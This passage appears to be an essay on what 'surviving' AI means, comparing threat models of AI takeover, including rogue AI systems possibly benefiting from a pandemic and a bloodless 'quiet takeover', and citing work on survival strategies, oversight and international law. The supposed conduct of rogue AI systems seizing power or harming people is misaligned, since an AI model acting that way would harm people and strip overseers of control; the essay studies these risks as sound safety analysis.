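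Real measures differ in similar ways. Greenblatt notes that some could reduce deaths without stopping an eventual takeover. For instance, if there were many rogue AI systems, one might benefit from causing a pandemic, and better defences against disease could save a lot of people even if AI systems later took power. Someone who wanted to preserve a second attempt would prioritise power stations that people can shut down by hand, or chip factories that AI systems can't take over. Making AI care slightly about people is a good way to keep survivors alive, but an AI that cares only slightly might never let them replace it.

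Definitions of survival can hide these trade-offs. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes four bad outcomes: extinction; near-extinction, in which the human population is drastically smaller for thousands of years; loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices; and loss of control, in which AI systems rule politically but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. The paper counts the first three as failures to survive, but not loss of control alone. By this definition, humanity could survive the quiet takeover, even though nobody would get another attempt at safe AI.

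They invite readers to substitute their own terms, and say that this would not substantially affect their arguments. But it could affect what people choose to do. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne recommend different strategies for different ways of surviving. People who hope for a ban on more powerful AI should use accidents to win support for one. Those who rely on AI having harmless goals should try to cooperate with it, so that it is happy to coexist with people. Those who rely on oversight should work hard to prevent accidents and to monitor AI that might be misaligned. Cooperation could leave people safe and comfortable under AI rule, but a ban requires people to keep control after the accident so that they can enforce it.

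People concerned mainly with long-run prospects have reason to prepare for much more than alignment, though they may not need to start yet. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers the objection that the other challenges can wait because an aligned superintelligence could solve them. It also argues that if people get the most important challenges right, they will be able to correct their mistakes over time. So even someone who cares only about the distant future has a reason to protect human control first, unless they would trust AI rulers to correct mistakes better than people would.

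The choice of meaning may also affect what governments are obliged to do. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already requires states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely partly on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying preventive measures if delay may have irreversible consequences. A permanent loss of control would fit that description. But they also rely on the human right to life, which would be much harder to apply to a takeover that killed nobody. They acknowledge that AI affects many other human rights, and lawyers seeking to cover a bloodless takeover would probably have to start from those, such as the right to take part in government.
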